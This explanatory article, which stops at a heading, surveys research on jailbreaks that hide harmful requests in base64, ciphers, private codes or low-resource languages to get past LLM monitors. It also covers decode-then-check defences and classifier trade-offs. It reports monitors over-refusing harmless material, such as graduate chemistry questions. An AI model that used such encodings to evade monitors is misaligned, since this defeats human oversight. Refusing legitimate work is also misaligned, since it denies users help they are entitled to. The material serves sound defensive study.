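# Treating requests for ciphers, encodings and unusual formats as a warning sign of evasion

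## What does it mean to treat an encoding as a warning sign?

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers written requests. Companies that offer one to the public usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and many add a monitor as a further defence. A monitor is any system that checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity for anything it should flag. The most common kind is a classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these defences.

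Some attempted jailbreaks change the form of a request but not its substance. Language models can handle base64, Morse code, simple ciphers and many languages, and a monitor may handle them less well than the model it guards. Someone who wants harmful help can therefore ask for it in a form that the monitor fails to recognise. Treating an encoding as a warning sign means counting an odd format as some evidence of evasion, because evaders use odd formats. That evidence may be weak, since programmers, puzzle-setters and speakers of small languages routinely produce the same formats.

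In 2023, researchers described models' weakness to requests made in base64 or in another language. Developers have since built monitors with this weakness in mind, but *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025), which cites the 2023 work, argues that fixing one such attack gives no assurance about the next.

### Where a monitor can sit

The simplest place for a check is on the request, before the model answers, but it can also go on the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that used a classifier in each place. The reply classifier scored the reply again after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cut it off as soon as the score passed a threshold.

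Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a monitor reading only the reply can understand base64, but that other coded replies make no sense, or seem to mean something else, without the request. They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply and the request together. It first reads the request alone, then checks the reply against it in batches while the model is still writing. This classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model now had to read the replies.

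The remaining place to check for harm is inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and an activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts such a probe with a text monitor, a second language model that processes the guarded model's input and output. The probe reuses computation that the guarded model has already done, so it can score every token as it appears. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns prompts seeking help with cyberattacks from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also explains that this reuse keeps the extra computation small, because only the probe itself has to be run.

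Probes are also attractive for encoded messages. A text monitor has to interpret the characters itself, whereas a probe uses activations, the numbers the guarded model computed while interpreting them. If the guarded model has understood the message, its activations may carry some trace of the meaning, regardless of the encoding.

A flagged request also doesn't have to be refused. It can be escalated, meaning sent to a stronger check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. In an earlier version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, roughly 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the finished system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. A signal far too crude to justify a refusal might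 still justify a second check, and much of the disagreement over format as evidence arises because some people have refusal in mind and others have escalation in mind.

### Encodings, ciphers and hidden messages

Here is one proverb in three forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | Many hands make light work. |
| Base64 | TWFueSBoYW5kcyBtYWtlIGxpZ2h0IHdvcmsu |
| Letter shift of three | Pdqb kdqgv pdnh oljkw zrun. |

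An encoding is a public, reversible way of rewriting text that needs no secret key. Base64 takes the text three bytes at a time, which in English usually means three characters. It splits their 24 binary digits into four groups of six and replaces each group with a character from a fixed table of 64 printable characters. "Man" becomes "TWFu", and the proverb's 27 characters become 36. The table is public, so anyone can reverse the steps.

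*The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), which standardises base64, explains that people use it to store or move data through systems that accept only basic text characters. Email attachments and many small images in web pages are encoded this way. Base64 was never meant to keep data secret. Josefsson warns that it "visually hides" information without protecting it. For example, a user might paste a record of network traffic into a problem report without realising that the encoded text contains a readable password. Josefsson also notes that base64 text has a characteristic statistical signature, so a monitor can notice it easily.

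A cipher needs a rule or key to reverse it. NIST's *cipher*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, includes a key in its first definition. The key in the table's last row is three, so each letter moves three places along the alphabet: M becomes P and a becomes d. This is weak protection, since the English alphabet allows only 25 shifts and it is easy to try them all. The distinction between ciphers and encodings is also less clear in practice. ROT13, a shift of thirteen, is formally a cipher, but internet users have long used it to hide film spoilers and punchlines, and everybody involved knows the key.

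Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking text so that readers don't notice it. NIST's *steganography* entry also emphasizes hiding "the existence of the communication". For example, the first letters of these three sentences spell TEA: "Tulips came early this year. Everyone admired them. Anna took photographs." Unlike a base64 string, these sentences show no obvious sign that anything needs decoding.

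A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models and monitors, even if it has millions of speakers. Unlike the others, it involves no rewriting, and the person may simply be using the language they speak at home. "Unusual format" is the loose term for all of the above and for anything else that a monitor rarely processes, such as a recipe written backwards.

### What exactly gets flagged

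"The user used an encoding" can describe quite different events, and a monitor built to catch one of them may miss the others.

Sometimes the text arrives already encoded, as when a programmer pastes in an error log containing a long base64 string and asks what went wrong. A monitor on the request can detect the string from its characters alone, but the encoding very likely came from software rather than from any choice the programmer made.

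Sometimes a user asks for an encoded reply. For example, a teacher might want ten quiz answers in a letter-shift cipher so that pupils who glance at the sheet won't read them by accident. The request is in plain English, so a program that searches for strange-looking strings won't find it, and a monitor can detect it only by understanding the instruction. The teacher chose the format, so the encoding is somewhat better evidence of purpose than encoded text in a pasted log, even though the purpose here is good.

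Sometimes the user tries to agree on a private code with the model. For example, two friends playing a spy game might tell it that from now on "umbrella" means yes and "teapot" means no. Every later message is in ordinary English, and a monitor that missed the agreement will misread them all. Catching the agreement itself is therefore important, and Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier that screens requests to block attempts to establish coded communication. Anyone can decode a public encoding later, but the key to a private code may exist only in that one conversation.

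A conversation can contain more than one of these, as when a base64 message asks for a base64 answer. Each still needs its own count, because a statistic on "encoded requests" that mixes pasted logs with invented codes would be hard to use.

### Flags on format and flags on content

A format-based flag depends only on how text is written, while a content-based flag depends on what the text means. A monitor with the rule "flag all base64" would flag the base64 proverb, but one that decodes the line and checks its meaning would let it through, because it is only a remark about teamwork.

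Content-based and format-based flags can disagree in the other direction too. The host of a quiz night might set up a monitor to stop contestants from getting answers out of the model. A contestant who types "What is the answer to question four?" sets off a content-based flag but not a format-based one, because the question is in plain text. If the contestant sends the same question in base64, it sets off the format-based flag immediately, but it sets off the content-based flag only if the monitor can decode it.

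The main reason to look at format is that a content-based monitor may be unable to read a scrambled message. If it raises no flag, an observer can't tell whether the message is harmless or the monitor failed to read it. A format-based flag works without interpreting the message, so it can't distinguish an encoded message that hides cheating from one that contains a harmless proverb. It is also nearly useless against good steganography, which uses formats designed to look ordinary.

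Two numbers measure how well either kind of flag works. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose the quiz host's monitor flags every encoded message, and 1,000 messages come in over the evening. The counts are invented, and cheating stands in for harm.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
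|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get the answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The rule missed most cheats because they wrote in plain English. The false-positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. This is the share of innocent cases that were flagged, which differs from the share of flags that were wrong. The monitor raised 75 flags, and 45 of them, or 60%, were wrong. That figure also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful before considering any evidence (here 10%). Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor can reach a true-positive rate of 100% by flagging everything, or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing.

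### Encodings among other disguises

Changing the format is only one way to disguise a request, and perhaps not the most productive. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families by how they work. They then had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded.

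| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the context of the conversation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or a story | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters or presses | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in complexity | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets instructions against each other | 624 | 11.9% |
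| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Distorts the surface of the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

Encoding and obfuscation came last among the seven families, with 13 successes in 139 conversations. I wouldn't lean on the ranking.

There were so few successes that the gap between 9.4% and the 11.0% for privilege escalation could easily be chance, and many conversations combined techniques from several families. A model as small as Minerva-7B may also garble encoded text, in which case the attack fails because the model can't process the encoding, regardless of its safeguards. A more capable model would not have this problem.

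Giarrusso and colleagues divide this broad family into six sub-types: altered spelling, words split into pieces, rewording, "linguistic encoding", trigger phrases, and instructions hidden inside another structure, such as a file. Linguistic encoding includes Base64, alternative scripts and low-resource languages, although the taxonomy then treats the languages as a separate case. The grouping makes sense for a study of mechanism, because all of these give a safety filter text it wasn't built to handle. But it is a poor guide to intent, because it puts a person's native language in the same category as deliberately transformed text. None of the six sub-types covers negotiating a private code.

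Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect jailbreak attempts. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks from across the families and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 caught 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when its instructions included the taxonomy. The test included no harmless conversations, so it yields no false-positive rate, and some of the improvement may simply reflect a greater tendency to flag conversations.

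## Why do safety checks miss encoded text, and does decoding it first help?

Encoded text can get past safety checks at two points. The model may answer a request it would have refused in plain English, and the monitor may fail to flag the request. These two failures have different causes and different fixes.

### Two gaps

A language model learns to read from an enormous amount of text, including base64, letter shifts and informal spelling. Its safety training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and consists mostly of requests in ordinary prose. A model can therefore learn to refuse a request in English without learning to refuse the same request in base64. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed this explanation in 2023, and Bin Safi (2026) notes in *Recoverable but Unused* that most later work has adopted it.

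The second gap is between the ciphers a model can read and those its monitor can read. A monitor has to check every message, so developers tend to make it smaller and cheaper to run than the model it guards, and smaller models can usually read fewer ciphers. A monitor that can't read a message will probably label it harmless, because nothing in the message resembles the harmful text in the monitor's training data.

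Base64 encodes text in groups of three characters, so the encoded form of a word depends on where the word falls within a group. In "my tea", the word "tea" becomes dGVh, but "a tea" becomes YSB0ZWE=, which doesn't contain dGVh. A classifier that has learned one encoded form of a word can therefore miss the same word when it moves by a single character. *Base64Bench*, a test of how well models encode and decode base64, gives the overlap between characters in the encoding as a reason the task is fairly hard for a model that processes tokens, but describes the models' results as impressive. Simple ciphers are easier still. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, found that even the quick versions of current models could read a letter shift of thirteen.

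Some monitors perform much worse on encoded text. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open monitors, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in plain English and in 19 rewritten forms. In plain English, the monitors flagged 98 and 99 of the harmful requests, but also 23 and 45 of 100 harmless requests on similar topics. They flagged none of the harmful requests in base64, and neither flagged more than two in any true cipher.

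A monitor might also understand a harmful message and still pass it. To test this, Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained an activation probe to recognise harmful requests in plain English, then applied it to the monitors' activations on the rewritten requests. With invisible characters scattered through the text, about 8% of requests to Llama Guard 3 and 7% of those to WildGuard registered as harmful on the probe but still got past the monitor. Further training on which texts to flag could fix those cases, but it would do little for text that the monitor can't read.

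It is hard to tell whether a monitor failed to recognise harm or recognised it and ignored it. In the first analysis, a monitor appeared to recognise harm and ignore it most often with a letter-shift cipher, at 77 requests in 100. But the language model that monitor was built from couldn't decode the cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly picking up something superficial. For true ciphers, Zhang, Feng and colleagues leave open whether the monitors understood anything. They also found little sign that either monitor reacted to odd formatting itself, so a developer who wants a format-based flag would have to add one.

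Both gaps matter only if the guarded model can read the message. Small models often can't, and this complicates most experiments on the subject.

### Asking the model to decode first

Bin Safi tested ten open models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on harmful requests in three pairs of scripts. The pairs were Arabic and Arabizi (Arabic spelled informally in Latin letters and digits), Hindi and ITRANS (a fixed mapping from the Devanagari script to basic Latin characters), and English and leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters). In most cases, the models refused far less often when requests used the second script in a pair. Qwen3-4B, for instance, refused 94% of the requests in Arabic but 5% in Arabizi.

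Bin Safi tested whether safety checks fail because models don't understand the rewritten requests. The test showed a model each rewritten request with four similar candidate meanings and recorded which answer letter the model rated most probable. The model wrote no reply, so it couldn't refuse. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It chose correctly for 56.5% when the candidates were in English, which prevented it from simply matching sounds between two spellings of Arabic.

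The models could often read the request and didn't refuse it, which resembles the first gap, but they seldom complied either. Averaged over the ten models, 64.2% of replies to Arabizi requests were about something else. Across all 12,000 replies in the study, only 1.0% contained specific, usable harmful content. The models could work out the meaning when asked for it, but usually failed to do so while writing a reply.

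If that is right, making a model decode the request first should bring the refusals back. Bin Safi tried this with five of the models and 50 requests per script pair. Each model saw the same requests in three ways. It received the rewritten request directly, or it first converted the request to the native script and then answered its own conversion, or it received the correct native-script text. The last of these gives the refusal rate that perfect decoding would produce. These are the average refusal rates for the five models:

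| Script pair | Rewritten | Decoded by the model first | Native script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| English and leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% |
| Arabic and Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% |

Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script, stayed level in one and fell in three. Some of the gains are tiny. The Arabizi gains of 6 to 10 percentage points in three models are each only three to five requests out of 50.

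The benefit depended on how accurately the model decoded. ITRANS follows fixed rules, and the models' conversions had a character similarity of 0.85 to 0.92 to the correct text, where 1 would be identical. Arabizi has no standard spelling, and its conversions reached only 0.45 to 0.80, with little change in refusals. Over all 15 combinations, similarity had a correlation of 0.62 with the share of lost refusals that came back. Llama 3.2 3B decoded leetspeak poorly, and its refusals fell from 74% to 42%. Without that case, the correlation is still about 0.58.

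In the second step, the model receives only its own conversion. If the conversion has turned the key word of a harmful request into something innocent, the model answers an innocent request. Bin Safi saw this happen with Arabizi. Refusals were rare, yet specific harmful content stayed between 0% and 2%, and poor decoding mostly produced useless answers.

I would hesitate to count that as protection. The largest model in the study, Gemma 3 27B, also gave specific harmful content in Arabizi most often, at 4.0% of requests. Confusion may protect models less as they get better at reading such text, and the study included no frontier models.

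### Counting confusion separately

Confused replies are hard to score with only two categories, because neither may fit. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) uses four. For example, a quiz host might tell a model not to give out answers, and a contestant might then ask for one in base64.

| Outcome | What the model did | Example at the quiz |
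|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Understood the request and helped | Gives the answer |
| Safe response | Understood the request and gave no usable help | Declines |
| Comprehension failure | Misunderstood the request | Sends a recipe for tomato sauce |
| Indeterminate | Left too little to judge | Sends a blank or garbled reply |

In the study, Mistral 7B answered a harmful base64 request with a recipe for tomato sauce, and Gemma 3 4B answered another with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Models often wrote that they had decoded the message successfully before going on to an unrelated task.

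Maddula used a language model to write 300 harmful requests and presented each one in plain text and in six altered forms, including base64. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters produced 10,500 replies. Simple rules classified the blank replies and short refusals, and a much larger model classified the rest.

| Outcome | Plain text | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 22.9% | 0.1% |
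| Safe response | 76.9% | 32.9% |
| Comprehension failure | 0.3% | 65.6% |
| Indeterminate | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The main effect of base64 was that the models stopped understanding the requests. Of the 343 replies that were harmful in plain text, 299 became comprehension failures in base64 and only 34 became safe responses. Counting every reply without harmful help as a refusal would therefore wrongly suggest that base64 made the models much safer, while counting everything except real refusals as a successful attack would wrongly suggest that it defeated them about two-thirds of the time.

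Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain-text requests but misunderstood 96.7% of the base64 ones, so safety training explains almost none of its apparent good behaviour in base64. A more capable model with equally weak training might understand the same messages and comply. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, gave safe responses to 83% of the base64 requests.

Maddula counted a short refusal as a safe response whether or not the model had understood the request, so some of these refusals may have been reactions to the format. The 65.6% figure could be too high, because the judging model labelled replies as comprehension failures more often than a human checker did. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether these models misread harmless base64 as often.

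### Decode, then check

Asking the guarded model to decode its own input still relies on that model to refuse. The alternative is to decode the message and pass the plain text to an ordinary monitor.

The quiz host's monitor, for example, flags any request for an answer. A contestant sends this:

V2hvbyBwaCBkcXZ6aHUgd3py

1. The pipeline first looks for a scheme it knows. The string uses only characters from the base64 table, and its length is a multiple of four, so base64 is a reasonable guess.
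2. It reverses the base64 and gets "Whoo ph dqvzhu wzr".
3. It checks whether the result reads like a language. It doesn't, so the pipeline looks for another scheme. It tries all 25 letter shifts and runs a language detector on each result. Moving every letter back three places gives "Tell me answer two".
4. It passes that sentence to the monitor, which flags it.

This message was enciphered and then encoded in base64. A pipeline that stopped after one round of decoding would have given the monitor "Whoo ph dqvzhu wzr", which the monitor would probably have let through. The pipeline therefore has to keep decoding until the text is readable or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. It also needs a rule for text that never becomes readable. It could escalate such a message, but that would mean flagging the message for its format.

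A wrong decoding can look like a successful one. Under a letter shift of three, "cold" becomes "frog". A pipeline that receives "frog" finds an English word immediately, so it may stop without trying to decode it. Long messages rarely have two readable versions, so this is mainly a problem with single words and very short phrases.

The pipeline can also decode text that nobody encoded. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for four consecutive characters from the base64 table, so the ordinary word "Many" would match. Decoding that word as base64 gives the digit 1 and two bytes that aren't valid text. A sensible pipeline would discard this result and keep the original. *Reflex-Guard* also puts the word "DECODED" before any decoded text and treats that label as a useful sign of an attack. A harmless decoded message would carry the same label, so the classifier's verdict would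 partly depend on the message's format.

When rule-based decoders fail, they usually produce gibberish, which software can detect. A language model used as a decoder may instead make up a fluent, harmless sentence, much as Mistral 7B made up the mention of tomato sauce. The monitor would then approve that sentence instead of checking what the user actually wrote.

The harm from a decoding error depends on which version of the message the guarded model answers. In the experiment with ITRANS and Arabizi, the model answered its own decoding, so when it invented a sentence, its reply was irrelevant. A pipeline can instead check the decoded text and then let the model answer the original message. This protects honest users from the decoder's mistakes. But if the decoder misreads the original and the guarded model reads it correctly, the model may answer a request that the monitor never checked.

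### How much does decoding help?

Decoding first can look excellent when the encoding schemes are known in advance. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary software to reverse base64 and letter shifts, and a translation service for Zulu, before passing the text to Llama Guard. It also gave Llama Guard extra training on disguised harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that Llama Guard flagged rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for base64, and from 4.84% to 84.91% for letter shifts.

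It isn't clear how much of this came from decoding. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, only three of which the decoder was built to reverse, Yang and colleagues tested each part separately:

| Version | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With extra training | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

Decoding added 18.6 points by itself, but less than two points on top of the extra training. The version with extra training and no decoder did suspiciously well. It flagged 92.31% of requests overall, so even if it caught every request of the other seven kinds, it must have flagged about 74% of those in base64, letter shifts and Zulu. It had fewer than 200 training examples of each kind, and all its training examples were harmful, so it seems more likely that the monitor learned to associate these formats with harm than that it learned to decode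 them. Yang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 1.12%, but only on plain English, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test with two models that accept both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, five monitors and eleven ways of disguising a request. Five of the disguises were text (set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, base64 and program code), and the other six put the request in an image. The guarded model first transcribed any image and restated the request in plain English. The monitor then checked the restatement, and if the monitor didn't flag it, the model answered the original request.

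For each of 100 harmful requests, Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the eleven disguises worked, because a real attacker can try them all. With the best monitor for each model and no decoding, the average disguise succeeded less than about 20% of the time, but at least one disguise succeeded for 66% of the requests on Qwen2.5-VL and 82% on InternVL3.

To measure lost usefulness, they used 300 harmless requests from a benchmark of wrongful refusals, each presented once as text and once as an image. They compared a monitor alone, one that read the decoded text, and one that read the text both before and after decoding. The first table shows that, with no monitor, at least one attack succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL for 89% of harmful requests.

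| Monitor | Alone | Decoded text | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% |

The second gives the share of harmless requests refused, which was 26% with no monitor.

| Monitor | Alone | Decoded text | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
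| WildGuard | 48% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 44% | 47% | 62% |

Checking only the decoded text helped three monitors and made two worse, but none of these changes remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Checking both the encoded and decoded text reduced successful attacks for every monitor on both models, but also increased refusals of harmless requests. None of the 30 combinations of model, monitor and set-up kept successful attacks to 40% or less while refusing under 70% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 had the best trade-off, with 17 percentage points fewer successful attacks and about 7 points more refusals, though an attacker could still succeed with 49% of the requests.

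These refusal rates don't predict what ordinary users would see, since the harmless requests were borderline ones that models tend to refuse wrongly. The added refusals of harmless requests after decoding also came mainly from images. With WildGuard, decoding raised refusals of harmless images from 17% to 57%, because the monitor could now read and flag them. For harmless text, refusals fell from 79% to 68%, apparently because a plain restatement softens borderline wording. The combined figures therefore probably make decoding look worse than it is for encoded text alone.

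### Where recovery fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a separate model judge whether Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 preserved the original request when they restated it. Neither did so for any of the 100 base64 messages. This did little harm, because base64 attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded only 1% of the time even without the defense.

Decoding caused more trouble with program code, where the restatement tended to describe the outward programming task and leave out the request inside it. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of these messages when it read the original code for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 21% after decoding. This drop explains why decoding made that monitor worse overall, and is a good reason to keep checking the original as well.

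Text scattered across an image was also difficult, because a one- or two-sentence restatement lost the connection between the pieces. The raw transcription kept more of the pieces. WildGuard flagged 29% of these requests from the restatement alone and 84% when it also had the transcription.

Neither model decoded text well. Across the five text disguises, Qwen2.5-VL's restatement preserved the request 18.6% of the time and InternVL3's 13.2%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a decoder about ten times larger with two of the monitors. It did better on images but worse on several of the text disguises, with no clear overall gain. The comparison left out two of the eleven disguises, including program code, so it doesn't settle whether a stronger decoder helps. Both guarded models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and a decoder that reads base64 well would at least remove the total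 failure on base64.

The decoder's instructions also made a large difference. On nine of the disguises, one rewording reduced successful attacks from 45% to 28%, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 63.5% to 78.5%. Adding a separate defence, which paraphrases the message several times and takes a majority vote, reduced successful attacks to 30% across all eleven disguises. This was the study's best safety result, but the refusal rate was 84%. Decoding also nearly doubled the running time.

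### Schemes that the pipeline doesn't know

All of these pipelines have to recognise an encoding and know how to reverse it, which is possible with Base64 and simple letter shifts. They may not detect text hidden by steganography, and so never try to decode it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues excluded steganography from their study because it leaves no legible message to recover.

A filter's success on familiar encodings is therefore weak evidence that it will catch unfamiliar ones. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a filter meant to stop leaks of secret data let nothing through in the encodings it was built to reverse, but 33% of attempts succeeded with an encoding its developers hadn't anticipated. Developers can add that encoding to the filter's list once they know about it, but not a private code that a user invents in a single conversation.

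## Can a classifier learn to block the request for a code itself?

Before using a private code, the user has to explain it to the model, usually in ordinary language. A classifier that recognises the explanation can stop the conversation before any coded message appears. Anthropic trained a classifier to do this as part of the system that guards its Claude models.

### Why the classifier looks for codes

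The 2025 system that Sharma and colleagues described had one classifier for requests and another that read only the replies. Suppose one of the friends in the spy game asks a question, and the model replies "Teapot", their code for no. The reply classifier can't tell what this means, however well trained it is, because the explanation is in another part of the conversation.

The request classifier therefore looked for harmful requests and also blocked attempts to set up coded communication or to disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without the request. In effect, blocking these attempts protected the reply classifier from text it couldn't interpret.

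Sharma and colleagues published the instructions for a version that covered chemical weapons. The instructions tell the classifier to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, an unfamiliar language or any similar way of encrypting messages, whatever those messages say. This format-based flag is unusual because the classifier has to recognize that the user is proposing a code, though not what the user wants it for.

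The rule as written is broader than its purpose requires. The reply classifier needed protection only from replies that make no sense without the request, and base64 isn't one of them, since anyone can decode it on its own. A novelist who teaches the model an invented language for a fantasy story would still break the rule. The teacher who wants quiz answers in a letter-shift cipher is a borderline case, because the model already knows the cipher. The programmer with base64 in an error log should be safe, because the programmer hasn't proposed a code.

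The instructions also require flagging any completely unintelligible conversation so that Anthropic can investigate it further. That is a good reason to escalate the conversation, but in this system flagging it meant refusing it.

The rule's effect is also hard to measure. The request classifier is a language model that completes a sentence about whether the conversation was harmful, and it has only two possible answers. A flagged conversation about an invented language gets the same label as one about making a chemical weapon, so a count of flags can't be used to work out how many came from the rule about codes.

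### How Anthropic trained it

Sharma and colleagues started with a list of rules, which they call a constitution. One part lists harmful topics, such as producing certain restricted chemicals. Another lists harmless topics, from the chemistry of baking to writing a film review. The harmless list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, because this classifier covered only chemical weapons. A language model without safety training then generated requests and replies on these topics, and another model filtered out accidental refusals.

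Sharma and colleagues next rewrote the examples while keeping their meaning, using methods that included translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these. They then added ordinary harmless requests and replies from contractors. Classifiers trained with more of the rewriting methods generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

DecipherGuard's extra training used only harmful examples, which probably taught its monitor to associate certain formats with harm. Anthropic's synthetic data also contained harmless examples, and a classifier trained on disguised examples of both kinds should be less likely to treat the disguise as proof of harm. But the rule about codes works against this, since it makes a proposed cipher harmful whatever the cipher contains. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details for security, and they don't explain how they labelled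 harmless requests that came with cipher instructions.

### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype designed for robustness above all else, and estimate that 183 actively participated. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a subject. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Few people would tolerate that, so the result is weak evidence of what a usable monitor can achieve.

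The revised system had smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics, more varied training data and new thresholds. To test it, Sharma and colleagues built jailbreak attempts around ten questions about chemical weapons, using known techniques and text transformations that included ciphers and translation. They discarded any attempt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so that attempts that only confused the model wouldn't count as successes for the defence. They also had a language model convert encoded replies into plain English before grading them.

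Some of the transformations also appeared in the training data, so Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts built from techniques that didn't. The model with classifiers blocked over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. This is much stronger evidence than a high score on familiar encodings. However, the 95% figure combines ciphers with role-play, rewording and every other technique, and there is no separate figure for attempts to agree on a code.

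False positives depended heavily on the subject:

| Harmless material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| 1,000 user conversations about chemistry | Blocked a further 3.4% |
| Easier chemistry exam questions | Flagged 1.50% |
| Harder, graduate-level chemistry questions | Flagged 26.05% |

A rise of 0.38 points is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic said when it announced the system that the rise wasn't statistically significant. The 26% is a more serious problem for a chemist. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to the classifier's limited understanding of technical material, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness.

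A public demonstration in February 2025 exposed more weaknesses. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got past all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the most successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to evade the reply classifier.

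So the request classifier missed some of the attempts that the rule about codes was meant to stop. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them.

### Reading the request and reply together

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could still hide a request inside harmless-looking material, or obtain a reply that made sense only alongside the request. Their exchange classifier evaluates the request and reply together. For the "Teapot" reply, its input includes the earlier message that explains the code, so it can recognize that the reply means no. The classifier now has the same information as the model it monitors, apart from anything the model remembers from other conversations.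 If it still misses the meaning, the likely cause is that it is less capable than the model at interpreting text.

An exchange classifier may also detect a disguised request from the model's reply after missing it in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the disguise often became detectable once the model began to reply, because the model reassembled the request in a way that resembled the ciphers that request classifiers learn to block. Their standard request classifier worked for this without special training when they showed it the reply as well.

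This is the most direct sign in either paper that training on ciphers helps with more than the obvious cases. Even if a user never mentions a code, the reply may look enough like one to trigger a classifier trained on ciphers. But this is an observation about why the attacks failed, and Cunningham and colleagues didn't test it with a classifier that lacked the cipher training.

### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second check

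Running an exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the activation probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For these exchanges, the system combines the probe's and classifier's scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

Out of every 10,000 queries in the month-long trial, about 550 went to the second check and about 5 failed it, a refusal rate of 0.05%.

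If a harmless user's request for a cipher raised the probe's score just enough to trigger the second check, the user would usually notice nothing. Under the 2025 design, the same level of suspicion could have ended the conversation.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes any queries that really were harmful, so false alarms are at most 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which had raised refusals by 0.38 points. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design with separate classifiers and measured a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the drop from that version is only about a third.

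### Did the newer systems stop more attacks?

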